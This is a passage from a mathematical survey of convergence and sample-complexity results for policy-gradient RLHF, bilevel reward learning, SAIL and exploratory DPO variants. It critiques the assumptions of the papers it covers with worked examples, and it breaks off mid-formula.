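Here κ measures how strongly ν₀ pulls neurons back and is 1 for a standard Gaussian. C bounds how fast the reward gradient changes as one neuron moves, and L bounds how fast it changes as the whole distribution moves. Under this condition, the penalised objective has a unique maximiser ν*, and the Wasserstein distance from ν to ν* shrinks at least as fast as e^(−ct). This distance is how far, in root mean square, the neurons would have to travel to turn one distribution into the other.

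Comparing two training runs that receive the same noise shows why. Weight decay draws corresponding neurons together at a rate of at least (σ²/2)·κ, and the reward gradient pushes them apart at a rate of at most C + L. If the first rate is larger, the two runs merge wherever they started.

The penalty therefore has to outweigh the reward, which limits what the policy can learn. Kerimkulov and colleagues work out the constants for a single-state problem with neurons of the form ψ(w)·tanh(g(a)). With a single feature g, rewards between −r and r, no entropy bonus and a standard Gaussian ν₀, the condition becomes σ²/2 > 2Br + 6B²r, where B bounds ψ and its first two derivatives. Since ν* scores at least as well as ν₀ on the penalised objective, its penalty can't exceed the largest possible gain in reward, 2r, so KL(ν* ‖ ν₀) is less than 1/(B + 3B²). Pinsker's inequality limits how much an average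 can change when the KL divergence is small. Here it implies that the average of ψ differs from its value under ν₀ by less than 0.82, whatever B and r are, so the odds between any two actions can change by a factor of at most about 5.

In this example, training converges quickly only because the optimum is close to the policy that ν₀ gives. Kerimkulov and colleagues describe the strongly regularised case as lying between the kernel and mean-field regimes. They also note that Hu and co-authors proved convergence for any σ > 0 in supervised learning, where the objective is convex in ν.

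The dependence on width looks much better than in the kernel regime. Kerimkulov and colleagues, citing results for related systems, put the error of a network with m neurons and step size η at order 1/m + η throughout training. This estimate omits the constants and still assumes exact gradients.

### Actor-critic learning with a moving critic

*Wasserstein Flow Meets Replicator Dynamics* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) applies mean-field analysis to a critic that averages its neurons' outputs and multiplies the result by a constant α. The actor has no separately trained network and follows the same exponential update as in the PPO analysis. The actor and critic learn at the same time, but the critic learns faster.

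In the limit of infinite width and continuous time, with the critic α^(3/2) times as fast as the actor, the average shortfall over a run of length T is of order

1/T + α^(−1/2) + α^(−3/4)·T^(−1/2).

The middle term doesn't shrink with more training, so reducing it tenfold requires making α 100 times larger and the critic's relative speed 1,000 times larger. The coverage condition is milder than in the first neural theorem. The concentrability coefficient compares the best policy's data with a fixed base distribution, so it can't grow when the current policy becomes nearly deterministic. But the training data must start from that base distribution. The theorem also assumes that wide two-layer networks can represent the rewards and transitions.

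Zhang and colleagues present the result as going beyond the kernel regime because the critic's features can move. The features move a distance of order 1/α, which doesn't depend on the network's width m. The kernel regime corresponds to α = √m, so the distance shrinks to zero as the network widens.

However, the two bounds together allow the features to move less as the shortfall shrinks. A shortfall of ε requires α of order 1/ε², which limits the movement of the features to order ε². With all constants set to 1, a shortfall of 0.1 allows the neurons to move about 0.01. The algorithm enforces the limit by resampling the critic's initial weights whenever they have moved too far, which discards any features the critic has learned. Zhang and colleagues write that their update "falls into the lazy-training regime". The theorem allows some feature learning but doesn't show that the learned features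 are better than the random ones or that they speed up training.

### Moving actions instead of neurons

The more recent *Global Convergence of Wasserstein Policy Gradient for Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Gao and Li, 2026) uses similar mathematics to move the distribution of actions in each state. The method involves no neurons, and the theorem doesn't cover a policy network.

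The actions are vectors, such as the forces a robot applies at its joints. Each update shifts every action a in the current distribution to

a + η·∇_a Q(s,a) + √(2βη)·ξ,

where ξ is standard Gaussian noise. The natural gradient makes good actions more likely, whereas this method moves actions towards better ones. The objective is equivalent to expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from a Gaussian reference policy, and Q includes the resulting penalty on large actions.

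With a single state, the shortfall identity gives J(π*) − J(π) = β·KL(π ‖ π*). The squared length of the gradient, measured by how far the actions move, is β² times the average of |∇_a log(π/π*)|². By a log-Sobolev inequality with constant λ, this average is at least 2λ·KL(π ‖ π*). The PL condition therefore holds with μ = βλ, and the shortfall shrinks at least as fast as e^(−2βλt).

With many states, Zhu and colleagues apply a similar inequality to the state with the largest shortfall. This multiplies the rate by 1 − γ and needs no coverage assumption. For discrete updates with exact gradients of Q, a constant step size η brings the policy to within an error proportional to η. With decreasing step sizes, the policy reaches a shortfall of ε after on the order of 1/ε updates.

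The constant λ can be tiny. For a single state with rewards between 0 and 1 and a reference variance of 1, the worst-case bound is λ = e^(−1/β). The guaranteed rate is 0.14 at β = 0.5 but only 0.000009 at β = 0.1. When the reward has two separate peaks, noise has to move actions across the low-reward region between them, and a smaller β means less noise. Zhu and colleagues note that the continuous-time natural gradient converges at rate β without this exponential factor, although the known proof requires a stronger condition on the starting policy.

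The method doesn't apply directly to text, because tokens are discrete and Q has no gradient with respect to a token.

### Comparison with the kernel regime

| | Feature learning | Rate | Finite width | Regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (kernel regime, natural gradient) | Almost none | T^(−1/2), best iterate | Explicit but enormous | None |
| Agazzi and Lu | Unrestricted | None, and convergence is assumed | Matches the limit at each fixed time, with no bound on width | Entropy bonus of any strength |
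| Kerimkulov and colleagues | Limited by the pull towards ν₀ | e^(−ct), for the penalised objective | Error of order 1/m, from related work | Strong penalty on the neurons |
| Zhang and colleagues | Critic only, of order 1/α | 1/T plus terms that depend on α | Infinite width only | None in the objective |

Only one of the mean-field theorems here leaves the features unrestricted, and it gives no convergence rate. The two that give rates keep the neurons near their initial or reference distribution. These results leave open whether feature learning helps policy gradient reach the optimum for language models.

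These papers all study maximising a given reward, not a preference objective, so their results could at most describe the stage of RLHF after the reward model is fitted. Offline DPO may be easier to analyse with mean-field theory. If a whole response counts as one action, the normalising constant cancels from the DPO loss, which then depends only on differences between scores. The loss is convex in these differences, which are linear in ν, so the problem has the same convexity as supervised learning. The argument fails for a token-level softmax, because the normalising constants of different partial responses don't cancel. It also fails for online DPO, because the distribution of comparisons changes with the policy.

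## Neural-network proofs for learning from preferences: the bilevel approach

The theorems so far take the reward as given. In online preference-based fine-tuning, developers fit the reward to comparisons of the policy's own responses and then train the policy to maximise that reward. This training changes the policy's responses, and comparisons of the new responses may favour a different reward. The literature calls this distribution shift.

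Du and co-authors published an early analysis of policy optimisation from comparisons in 2024. In *On the Global Convergence of Online RLHF with Neural Parametrization*, Gaur, Bedi and colleagues (2024) report that this analysis allows a neural network for the value function but requires a linear reward and does not account for distribution shift. They give its sample complexity as ε^(−18), which is 10^18 samples at ε = 0.1, before any constants. Gaur, Bedi and colleagues build on earlier work that treats the reward and the policy as one nested problem.

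### A reward that depends on its own policy

Write w for the weights of the reward model and θ for the weights of the policy. Let J(w,θ) be the policy's objective under reward w, and let G(w,θ) be the reward model's expected loss on comparisons of responses from policy θ. The bilevel problem is to minimise

Φ(w) = G(w, θ*(w)), where θ*(w) maximises J(w,θ) over θ.

Chakraborty and co-authors proposed this formulation for preference learning in their method PARL, and Ding and co-authors used it in SAIL. Ordinary online RLHF alternates between the two levels, fitting w with the policy held fixed and then training the policy with w held fixed. Neither step accounts for how a change in w will alter the next comparisons.

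The difference appears even with one prompt and two responses, A and B. Suppose people prefer A 73% of the time, so the true reward difference is 1. The reward model has a single weight w, its estimate of that difference. The reference policy gives each response a probability of 0.5, and β = 0.5, so the best policy for w gives A the probability σ(2w). Each comparison uses two independent draws from this policy. If both draws give the same response, the outcome is a coin flip and the loss is log 2, or about 0.693.

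For any fixed policy, the best fit is w = 1, so alternating training settles there and the policy gives A a probability of 0.88. But Φ is smallest at w ≈ 0.57, where that probability is 0.76. A smaller w makes the policy more random, so more pairs contain two different responses. Their outcomes are easier to predict than the 50/50 outcomes of pairs with identical responses. In this example, an algorithm that reached the global minimum of Φ would learn the wrong reward.

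### Differentiating through the best policy

The gradient of Φ has a direct part and a part that passes through the policy:

∇Φ(w) = ∇_w G + (dθ*/dw)ᵀ·∇_θ G, with dθ*/dw = −(∇²_θθ J)⁻¹·∇²_θw J.

At w = 1 in the example, the first part is zero because w = 1 is the best fit for a fixed policy. The second part is about 0.035, so gradient descent on Φ decreases w, moving it away from its true value.

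The second part needs the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J in θ. For a model with a billion weights, this matrix has 10^18 entries. The formula also requires a single best policy that changes smoothly with w. Saxena and Aggarwal (2026) point out in *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* that there may be many best policies and that they may jump as the reward changes. Without the KL penalty, both can happen with only two responses. The best policy always gives A when w > 0 and B when w < 0, and every policy is optimal at w = 0.

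The papers by Gaur and his co-authors avoid the Hessian with a penalty method that Kwon and co-authors developed for general bilevel problems. It replaces Φ with

Φ_δ(w) = min_θ [ G(w,θ) + (J(w,θ*(w)) − J(w,θ))/δ ].

The second term charges the policy for falling short of the best J, and a small δ makes the charge steep. The minimiser θ_δ is therefore a policy trained on J − δ·G, close to θ* but nudged towards a lower comparison loss. At a minimum, small changes in θ have no first-order effect, so the gradient needs only first derivatives in w:

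∇Φ_δ(w) = ∇_w G(w,θ_δ) + [ ∇_w J(w,θ*) − ∇_w J(w,θ_δ) ]/δ.

In the example at w = 1, ∇_w J is the probability of A. With δ = 0.1, the nudged policy lowers this probability from 0.8808 to 0.8772. Dividing the difference by δ gives 0.0356, compared with the exact value of 0.0355.

Dividing by δ makes the estimate sensitive to noise. If we estimated the two probabilities from independent samples, we would need about 1.7 million responses from each policy to reduce the standard error to 10% of their difference. Halving δ would roughly quadruple that number.

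### The 2024 claim of global convergence

The 2024 paper claims the first global convergence result for RLHF with neural networks. For each of T reward updates, the algorithm takes K gradient steps on two policies, one approximating θ* and the other θ_δ. Each policy step trains a critic with D layers of m neurons on n sampled transitions, and also uses B pairs of trajectories that people or a model compare. The algorithm then updates w with the penalty gradient.

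Theorem 1 bounds the squared gap between Φ and its optimum after the last update by a sum of terms, up to constants and logarithms:

1/T² + 1/(δ²K²) + 1/(δ²n) + 1/B + δ² + ε_bias + ε_approx² + m^(−1/6)·D^7.

The fifth term is the error from using Φ_δ instead of Φ. The last three measure how well the networks can represent what they have to learn. To bring the other terms down to ε, Gaur and colleagues set δ² = ε, T = ε^(−1/2), K = ε^(−1), n = ε^(−2) and B = ε^(−1). The total number of samples, n·K·T, is then ε^(−7/2). At ε = 0.01, this means 10 reward updates with 100 policy steps each and 10,000 transitions per step, or 10^7 samples. Because ε bounds the squared gap, the gap itself is then at most 0.1, and halving that bound takes 128 times as many samples. The required critic width is again impractical, since with ten layers and all constants set to 1, the last term falls to 0.01 only at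 a width of 10^54.

One step of the proof uses the claim that 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t² is at most 1/t, which is false from t = 2 onward. The 1/T rate still holds, because this step discards factors that shrink the early errors, and keeping them gives a sum of order 1/t.

The assumptions are a more serious problem.

The paper assumes gradient domination for the upper objective Φ, which implies that every stationary point of Φ is a global optimum. The two-response example violates this assumption, because Φ has a stationary point at w ≈ −0.9, where the loss is 0.77, compared with 0.66 at the optimum. If w starts below −0.9, gradient descent pushes it further down. The policy then gives B almost every time, so most pairs are identical, and their loss of 0.693 is lower than the loss from being confidently wrong.

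The paper's stated objective also scores the reward model by the probability it gives to the observed choice, without the usual logarithm. This moves the bad stationary point to about −0.73. The score is also flawed because, for any fixed policy, it always improves as w grows, even if people prefer A only 73% of the time.

**Distance to the best policy.** Another assumption is that the distance between θ and θ* is at most a constant times the shortfall in J. This conflicts with the smoothness of J whenever the optimum lies in the interior of the parameter space. A smooth function is flat at its peak, so the ratio of distance to shortfall grows without bound as θ approaches θ*. In the example at w = 1, where the optimum is θ = 2, the ratio is about 380 at a distance of 0.1 and 3,800 at a distance of 0.01.

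A more realistic condition bounds the distance by the square root of the shortfall. The same argument then needs K = ε^(−2) and n = ε^(−4), so the total rises to ε^(−13/2) samples, or 10^13 at ε = 0.01.

The paper derives gradient domination for the policy's objective J instead of assuming it, but the derivation needs two further conditions. First, the eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix F must all be at least a constant μ_F > 0 for every θ. Second, (1 − γ)·v·∇log π(a|s), where v = F⁻¹·∇J is the natural-gradient direction, must approximate the advantage of each action with a mean-squared error of at most ε_bias, averaged over the best policy's states and actions.

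By the performance difference lemma, the policy's shortfall is the average advantage over those same states and actions, divided by 1 − γ. The second condition lets one replace the advantage with the expression in v, and the first implies that v is no longer than ‖∇J‖/μ_F. If the gradients of log π have length at most M, then

J* − J(θ) ≤ (M/μ_F)·‖∇J(θ)‖ + √ε_bias/(1 − γ).

Gaur and colleagues cite Wang and co-authors' theorem for very wide networks to argue that ε_bias is small. But in a finite problem, a very wide network cannot satisfy the first condition. In each state, the gradients of log π average to zero over the policy's actions, so at most |A| − 1 of them are linearly independent. F is an average of products of these gradients, so its rank is at most |S|·(|A| − 1), the number of independent action probabilities. With 100 states and 10 actions, this limit is 900. Any network with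 more than 900 weights therefore has a direction in which the weights can move without changing the policy to first order, and F has a zero eigenvalue in that direction. The proof by Wang and co-authors avoids this conflict because it needs only an approximate solution of the natural-gradient equations, not an invertible F.

This counting argument does not apply to infinite state spaces, which the paper allows, or to text, where there are far more partial responses than any model has weights. But language models usually violate the condition for another reason. Adding the same vector to every row of the output matrix changes the scores of all tokens equally, which leaves the softmax output unchanged. F therefore has a zero eigenvalue for each such direction, unless the output matrix shares its weights with the input embeddings.

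The penalty gradient divides the difference between two estimates by δ, which multiplies any error in those estimates by 1/δ. Theorem 1 includes this factor for the sampling errors but not for ε_bias, ε_approx or the width term. With δ² = 0.01, the contributions of those three terms to the squared gap should be 100 times as large as they are in the theorem.

### From an optimality gap to a small gradient

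*On the Sample Complexity Bounds of Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (Gaur, Singh and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption about Φ and so reaches a weaker conclusion. It bounds the average of ‖∇Φ‖² over the reward updates by ε plus an approximation error, using about ε^(−3) samples.

They assume a uniform PL condition on the lower level, meaning J − δ·G satisfies the PL condition with the same constant for every reward and every small δ. This condition implies the square-root bound on the distance to the best policy, so the contradictory assumption is no longer needed. It also makes the policy steps converge exponentially fast, so K falls from ε^(−1) to about log(1/ε). The number of reward updates rises from ε^(−1/2) to ε^(−1), but the total still falls by a factor of ε^(−1/2).

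A small gradient does not imply a good reward model. In the two-response example, the gradient is zero at w ≈ −0.9, but the reward model ranks the responses in the wrong order and the policy gives the better one a probability of 0.14.

### A smooth policy that gets stuck

The third paper questions the PL condition itself. Gaur, Saxena and Aggarwal (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning*, construct a policy with one state, two actions and a single weight θ. The probability of the better action is

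p(θ) = 1/2 + (cos θ + ½·cos 2θ)/6.

Let the rewards be 1 and 0, with β = 0.5 and a uniform reference policy. The best choice is θ = 0, where p = 0.75 and the KL-regularised objective is 0.68. At θ = π, p is 0.417 and the objective is 0.41. But p has a local maximum there, so changing θ slightly in either direction makes the better action less likely. The gradient is zero, and gradient ascent started nearby converges to θ = π. The PL condition fails because it requires every stationary point to be a global optimum.

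The failure comes entirely from how the weight controls the policy. The usual explanations don't apply, because the policy is smooth, both actions always have a probability of at least 0.25, and a critic with two numbers represents the values exactly. A stronger KL penalty doesn't help either. The reference probability is 0.5, so near θ = π the penalty also pulls p up towards a value that small changes in θ cannot reach.

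The paper gives a second example with a more realistic network. If all the hidden weights of a tanh network with at least two hidden layers are zero, the output is zero and so is its gradient with respect to every weight. The policy then equals the reference policy. Uniform PL therefore fails on any region of weights that contains this point, unless the reference policy is already optimal.

These examples don't contradict the 2025 theorem, because it assumes the PL condition. Gaur and colleagues say this, and show that smoothness, exact critics and KL regularisation do not imply the condition, so one has to establish it separately for each kind of policy.

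### Deriving the curvature instead

The 2026 paper does so for a small region around the reference policy. It assumes that, at initialisation, the covariance matrix of the score's gradients has no eigenvalue below some λ > 0. The KL penalty then has curvature of at least (1 − γ)·λ at the reference policy. This curvature changes gradually with the weights, so at least half of it remains within a small ball. If β is large enough, the penalty's curvature outweighs the reward's contribution, so the lower-level problem has exactly one solution in the ball, and that solution changes smoothly with w.

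Kerimkulov and co-authors made a similar trade-off in the mean-field regime, with a similar drawback. For the two-response policy p = σ(θ) with a reward difference of 1, β must be at least about 0.96 for the objective to be concave on an interval that is centred on the reference policy and contains the optimum. The best policy then gives the better response a probability of at most 0.74.

The initial condition also limits how many parameters can be trained. The actor may have many wide layers, but a fixed map determines all its weights from r adjustable coordinates. If the gradients depend on the state only through M distinct contexts, r can be at most M·(|A| − 1), by the same rank argument as before. The paper's worked example has two contexts and two actions, so training adjusts only two numbers, however wide the network is. The critic uses fixed features, and the theorem requires them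 to represent the true values exactly.

Within these limits, the paper proves several things that its predecessors assumed. It shows that training stays inside the ball with high probability, even though the reward, both policies and both critics change at once. To handle the division by δ, the algorithm evaluates both policies on the same trajectories, with suitable weights, instead of sampling them separately. In the two-response example, this means drawing responses from the first policy and reweighting them to estimate the difference in the probability of A. Reaching a standard error of 10% then takes not 1.7 million responses but about 14, and the smaller number hardly depends on δ. A paired analysis of the critics shows that their errors nearly cancel in the same way.

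The theorem guarantees that, with about ε^(−2) samples, an iterate picked at random from the run has an expected ‖∇Φ‖² of order ε. The exponent matches a lower bound that Ji proved in 2026 for a general class of bilevel problems, although the settings differ. In a simulation of the worked example, the average squared gradient fell at about the predicted rate. On Walker Walk, a simulated robot task, the method's average return over five training runs was higher than that of an adapted version of the 2025 algorithm. The paper reports no experiments on language models.

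It proves that the mismatch between Φ and the true reward is not limited to the two-response case. In the worked example, the true reward corresponds to an upper-level parameter of 0.549, but Φ is smallest at 0.541. The policy trained at 0.541 earns slightly less true reward.

Saxena and Aggarwal avoid the curvature question by redefining Φ as the value of G at whatever policy a fixed training algorithm returns, so the best policy need not be unique. To differentiate this objective, they replace every reward the algorithm sees with a random one that has the same average. For example, if rewards lie between −1 and 1, a reward of 0.5 becomes +2 with probability 0.625 and −2 with probability 0.375. The reward model then influences training only through these known probabilities, so they can compute the gradient from the probabilities without differentiating through the training run.

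The method needs no PL condition and also handles constraints on the policy, such as a safety budget. Its sample complexity is ε^(−8) if both levels have accuracy ε, and it again guarantees only a small gradient at the upper level.

### Why the three rates are not comparable

If we ignore constants and logarithms, the rates in the three papers by Gaur and his co-authors give 10^7, 10^6 and 10^4 samples, respectively, at ε = 0.01, but ε does not measure the same thing in each paper.

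| Paper | What ε bounds | Main condition on the objective | Samples | At ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaur and colleagues, 2024 | Squared gap between Φ and its optimum, last iterate | Gradient domination for Φ, Fisher matrix bounded below | ε^(−7/2) | 10^7 |
| Gaur and colleagues, 2025 | Squared gradient of Φ, average over iterates | Uniform PL on the lower level | ε^(−3) | 10^6 |
| Gaur and colleagues, 2026 | Squared gradient of Φ, random iterate | Positive covariance at the start, strong KL penalty | ε^(−2) | 10^4 |

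The last two rows also refer to different objectives. The 2025 paper defines Φ through a globally best policy, and the 2026 paper defines it through the best policy near the reference. The papers also count samples differently, with the 2024 paper counting a pair of whole trajectories as one sample and the 2026 paper counting every transition.

A squared gradient of 0.01 can also be a very weak target. In the two-response example, every w below −0.43 or above 0.1 meets it, although the optimum is 0.57.

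The later theorems seem to give only local guarantees mostly because, unlike the 2024 result, they don't assume gradient domination. If Φ satisfies gradient domination with constant C, its squared optimality gap is at most C²·‖∇Φ‖², so adding this assumption to either later theorem would turn it into a bound on the optimality gap too. The assumption implies that Φ has no bad stationary points, which none of the three papers proves for a neural policy.

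### SAIL and the shape of its objective

SAIL, by Ding and co-authors, removes the nesting by using DPO's substitution, which writes the reward in terms of the policy that is optimal for it. This leaves a single objective S(θ) to maximise. It is the negative of the DPO loss, but with both responses sampled from π_θ, so its full gradient has an extra term for how θ changes the distribution of pairs. The substitution is exact only if the policy class can represent the closed-form optimum for every reward under consideration. Gaur and colleagues criticised this assumption in 2024 because a neural network need not satisfy it.

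Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment*, analyse SAIL for log-linear policies. They note that the performance difference lemma no longer helps because the implied reward changes with the policy, so they study the curvature of S directly. Part of the curvature comes from the log-sigmoid, which is concave. Another part comes from the change in the sampling distribution. This part can have the opposite sign, and it grows as the policy moves away from its starting point θ₀.

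The paper's first theorem shows that S is strongly concave if β·‖θ − θ₀‖ stays below about 0.174, the features have length at most 1, and the Fisher matrix is bounded below. This region is already narrow, because the implied reward difference between any two responses is at most 0.35, so the policy can only represent win rates between 41% and 59%.

The two-response example shows that even this region is too large. Suppose A and B have the features +1 and −1, the starting policy is uniform, and β is still 0.5. S is then the negative of the Φ computed earlier. S stops being concave once θ falls 0.16 below its starting value, where β·‖θ − θ₀‖ is only 0.08 and the policy gives A a probability of 0.42. The example satisfies both of the theorem's assumptions, so the threshold of 0.174 cannot be right in general.

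Wu and colleagues' remedy doesn't depend on the exact threshold. They subtract a penalty, γ·KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), where γ is now the penalty's weight and the divergence runs in the opposite direction from the usual one. For a log-linear policy, the second derivative of this penalty is the Fisher matrix, the covariance of the features under π_θ. On a bounded set of weights, the curvature of S is bounded and the Fisher matrix is, by assumption, at least μ_F. A large enough γ therefore makes the whole objective strongly concave on that set, which implies the PL condition. The algorithm projects the weights back into the set after every step.

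The penalty also moves the optimum. In the two-response example, suppose the set contains every policy that gives A a probability between 0.12 and 0.88. Concavity then requires γ to be about 0.37, and the penalty lowers the best policy's probability of A from 0.76 to about 0.60. A larger set would include policies that are closer to deterministic, for which the Fisher matrix is smaller.

Wu and colleagues defend the log-linear assumption by pointing to fine-tuning that updates only a model's last layer. But the Fisher condition fails most clearly in this case, because adding the same vector to every row of the output matrix leaves the policy unchanged. Fixing one token's row would remove these redundant directions, though the remaining eigenvalues could still be tiny.

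For the penalised objective, the paper claims that about ε^(−1)·log(1/ε) samples are enough to reach an optimality gap of ε. For the original SAIL objective, it proves only that training reaches an approximate stationary point, with about ε^(−2) samples. It also reports that the penalised version outperforms SAIL on simulated robot tasks and in language-model fine-tuning, including runs that train only the last layer.

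## Proofs of how much preference data online learning needs

The bilevel proofs follow individual gradient steps. Other proofs assume that every round of training finds the exact optimum of its loss, and derive how many comparisons are needed to get close to the best policy π*. The assumption appears in each algorithm as an argmin or argmax. After collecting comparisons, the algorithm sets the new policy to the one with the lowest loss in a class Π. When Π consists of neural networks, nobody has proved that gradient descent finds that policy.

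These proofs concern exploration, or whether the model ever produces the responses it needs to learn from. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* shows that online DPO can fail to explore even with exact optimisation. With two possible responses and β below about 0.087, there is a reference policy for which online DPO, with constant probability, stays at least 1/8 below the optimum for ½·exp(1/(8β)) rounds. At β = 0.01, that is about 134,000 rounds of one comparison each. This happens because the reference policy hardly ever produces the better response, and comparing two copies of the worse one gives no information about which response is better.

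### Adding optimism to DPO

Exploratory preference optimisation (XPO), the method that paper proposes, makes two changes to online DPO. It draws one response of each pair from the current policy and the other, ỹ, from the reference policy. It also adds a term to the loss:

π_{t+1} = argmin over π in Π of { DPO loss on all comparisons so far + α·Σ_i log π(ỹ_i|x_i) }.

The new term encourages optimism by favouring policies that give the reference model's responses a low probability. If π is optimal for the reward r, then r(x,ỹ) − β·log(π(ỹ|x)/π_ref(ỹ|x)) equals β·log Z(x), whose average over prompts is the highest value the objective can reach. For a fixed reward of ỹ, a policy that makes ỹ less likely therefore implies a higher attainable value. Optimism, which means acting on the most favourable view that fits the data, is a standard exploration principle in reinforcement learning because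 it leads either to a high reward or to new data that correct the view.

Suppose the reference policy almost always gives response A and almost never B. Until the data contain a comparison between them, the DPO loss is the same for every policy, so the added term selects the policy in Π that gives A the lowest probability. That policy produces B, and the next comparison is between B and A. If B keeps losing, the DPO loss outweighs the added term and the policy goes back to producing A.

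The proof starts from an identity for the shortfall. Let e(y) = β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − r(y), which is the error of the policy's implied reward up to a constant. For a single prompt,

J(π*) − J(π) = β·E_ref[ log π(y) − log π*(y) ] + E_π[e(y)] − E_ref[e(y)].

The optimism term controls the first expectation. The other two compare the reward error on the policy's own responses with the error on the reference policy's responses, which is what XPO's pairs measure. But the data come from earlier policies. The current policy might favour responses that none of them produced, and the implied reward could be badly wrong for those responses.

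A quantity called coverability limits how often this can happen. It is the smallest constant C_cov for which some distribution μ satisfies π(y|x) ≤ C_cov·μ(y|x) for every policy π in Π, every prompt x and every response y. The algorithm doesn't need μ as an input, and μ need not resemble the reference policy. For a single prompt, C_cov equals the sum, over all responses, of the highest probability any policy in Π gives each one. With two responses it is at most 2, however rare one of them is under the reference policy. If each of a million responses has a policy in Π that produces it half the time, C_cov is at least 500,000.

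After T comparisons, the best policy found falls short by at most the order of

(V_max + R_max)·e^(2R_max)·√(C_cov·log|Π| / T),

up to logarithmic factors. R_max is the range of rewards, V_max bounds the range of the implied rewards, and |Π| is the number of policies in the class. The bound also assumes that Π contains π*. It has no factor of exp(1/β), so XPO needs far fewer comparisons than online DPO when β is small and the reference policy covers the good responses badly.

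The bound is still very weak for a language model. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has log|Π| of up to about 10^10, so a shortfall of 0.1 requires about 10^12 comparisons with every other factor set to 1. One of those factors is e^(4R_max), which is about 5 × 10^8 for a reward range of 5.

### Where the argmin becomes a problem

The optimism term also makes the optimisation harder. For log-linear policies, the DPO loss is convex in the weights but log π is concave, so their sum is generally non-convex. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* notes this and predicts that the problem will get harder as β shrinks.

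In the example with A and B, the minimiser gives B as much probability as Π allows, but gradient descent can fail to reach it because the slope of log π(A) with respect to B's score is −π(B), which is tiny at the reference policy. The optimism term therefore has the same plateau as the original objective. This plateau doesn't affect the theorem, which assumes that the argmin is available.

The paper also tests XPO on a Llama-3 model with 8 billion parameters, in three rounds of training, each with a large batch. On the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, the final model has a length-controlled win rate of 29.4%, compared with 27.3% for the same procedure without the optimism term. The paper reports that different random seeds can change win rates by 3 to 4 points, so this difference could be noise.

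### Counting responses

Another way to be optimistic is to estimate the uncertainty directly. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the reward is linear in fixed features. In each round, the method fits a reward to the comparisons and chooses the policy that maximises the KL-regularised objective plus a bonus. The bonus is large when the policy's average features point in directions the data cover badly.

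These proofs bound the regret, which is the sum of the shortfalls over all T rounds, at order √T, so the average shortfall shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T. The constant in the bound contains a factor of about e^B, where B limits the size of the reward weights. The number of rounds needed to guarantee a given average shortfall grows with the square of this factor. At B = 5 the factor is about 150 and its square is about 23,000.

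The theorem assumes one new comparison per round but doesn't specify how to draw its two responses. With a small β, an optimistic policy may give the same response almost every time. If both responses come from that policy, they will usually be identical, and the uncertainty will not shrink.

For a table with a separate entry for each prompt x and response y, Bai and colleagues turn the bonus into an average of 1/√(N(x,y) + λ), where N(x,y) is the number of times the response appears in the data and λ > 0 is a constant. This formula suits data in which each response gets its own score. Comparisons contain less information, because a million comparisons of A with B give both responses a high count but don't show how either compares with C.

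Exact counts are also useless for text, because almost every long response is new. Bai and colleagues train a small network on top of the language model to estimate the counts. Each occurrence of a response is assigned a random coin flip, and the network learns to predict the flips. The average of N flips is typically about 1/√N in size, so the size of the prediction can be used to estimate N. Bai and colleagues report better results on instruction-following benchmarks, but the regret bound does not cover the estimated counts or the gradient training.

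### Comparisons that teach too little

Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, argue that earlier optimistic methods often compare the wrong responses. One method they criticize is VPO, by Cen and co-authors, which measures rewards relative to a fixed calibration policy and draws both responses from the current policy.

Li and Yan's example has three responses, A, B and C, with rewards 1, 0 and 0. The reference policy is uniform, and the calibration policy usually gives A. If the first comparison does not include A, the optimistic reward estimate is the lowest possible for A and the highest possible for at least one of the others. The policy then almost always produces B or C, and comparisons between them give no information about A. Li and Yan prove that, with probability at least 0.16, the policy stays at least 0.5 below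 the optimum for ½·exp(r_max/β) rounds, where r_max is the largest reward allowed in the estimates. With r_max = 1 and β = 0.1, that is about 11,000 rounds.

XPO avoids this failure by always drawing one response from the reference policy, but that can waste comparisons too. Suppose three responses have rewards 10, 8 and 0, and the reference policy almost always gives the one with reward 0. Both good responses beat it more than 99.9% of the time, so it takes thousands of comparisons to tell which is better. Comparing them directly would show the difference quickly, because the better one wins 88% of the time. Li and Yan prove that, with a small but fixed probability, every comparison in roughly the first 11,000 rounds goes the expected way, and the policy then gives the two good responses equal probability. At β = 0.1, this policy is about 0.93 below the optimum. The example is consistent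 with XPO's guarantee, which contains a factor exponential in the reward range.

Li and Yan instead draw one response from the current policy and the other from the previous one, and they recalibrate the reward against the current policy in every round. Once both good responses are common, the method compares them with each other. The regret is then of order

κ^β·T^((β+1)/(β+2)),

times a polynomial in the number of responses, r_max and log T, plus a term that doesn't grow with T except through logarithms. Here κ measures how strongly the reference policy can favour a response over one that people clearly prefer. If κ = 10^15, the factor κ^β is about 5.6 at β = 0.05 but about 3 × 10^7 at β = 0.5.

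The rate in T is slightly worse than √T. Reducing the average shortfall tenfold takes about 112 times as many rounds at β = 0.05 and 316 times as many at β = 0.5, compared with 100 times for √T. Li and Yan conjecture that any method without exponential factors must have a rate slower than √T. Their theorem covers a table of responses to a single prompt, and its bound is polynomial in the number of responses, so it gives no useful guarantee for 10^470 possible texts.

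### When better policies produce better data

The methods above change DPO to make it explore. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) shows that plain online DPO can also converge quickly if each batch is large enough. In each round, plain online DPO samples both responses in each pair from the current policy and minimises the DPO loss on the new batch alone.

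The proofs use log-linear policies π_θ ∝ π_ref·exp(θ·φ), with θ restricted to a ball of radius R that contains the optimum θ*. Coverage is measured by comparing the features' covariance matrices under different policies. Let C(r) be the smallest number such that, for every policy whose parameter is within distance r of θ*, the feature variance in every direction is at least 1/C(r) of its value under π*, the policy at θ*. Then C(0) is 1, and C(r) is at most e^(2r).

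If a round starts at distance r from θ*, the squared distance afterwards is of order

d·R²·C(r) / (λ·n),

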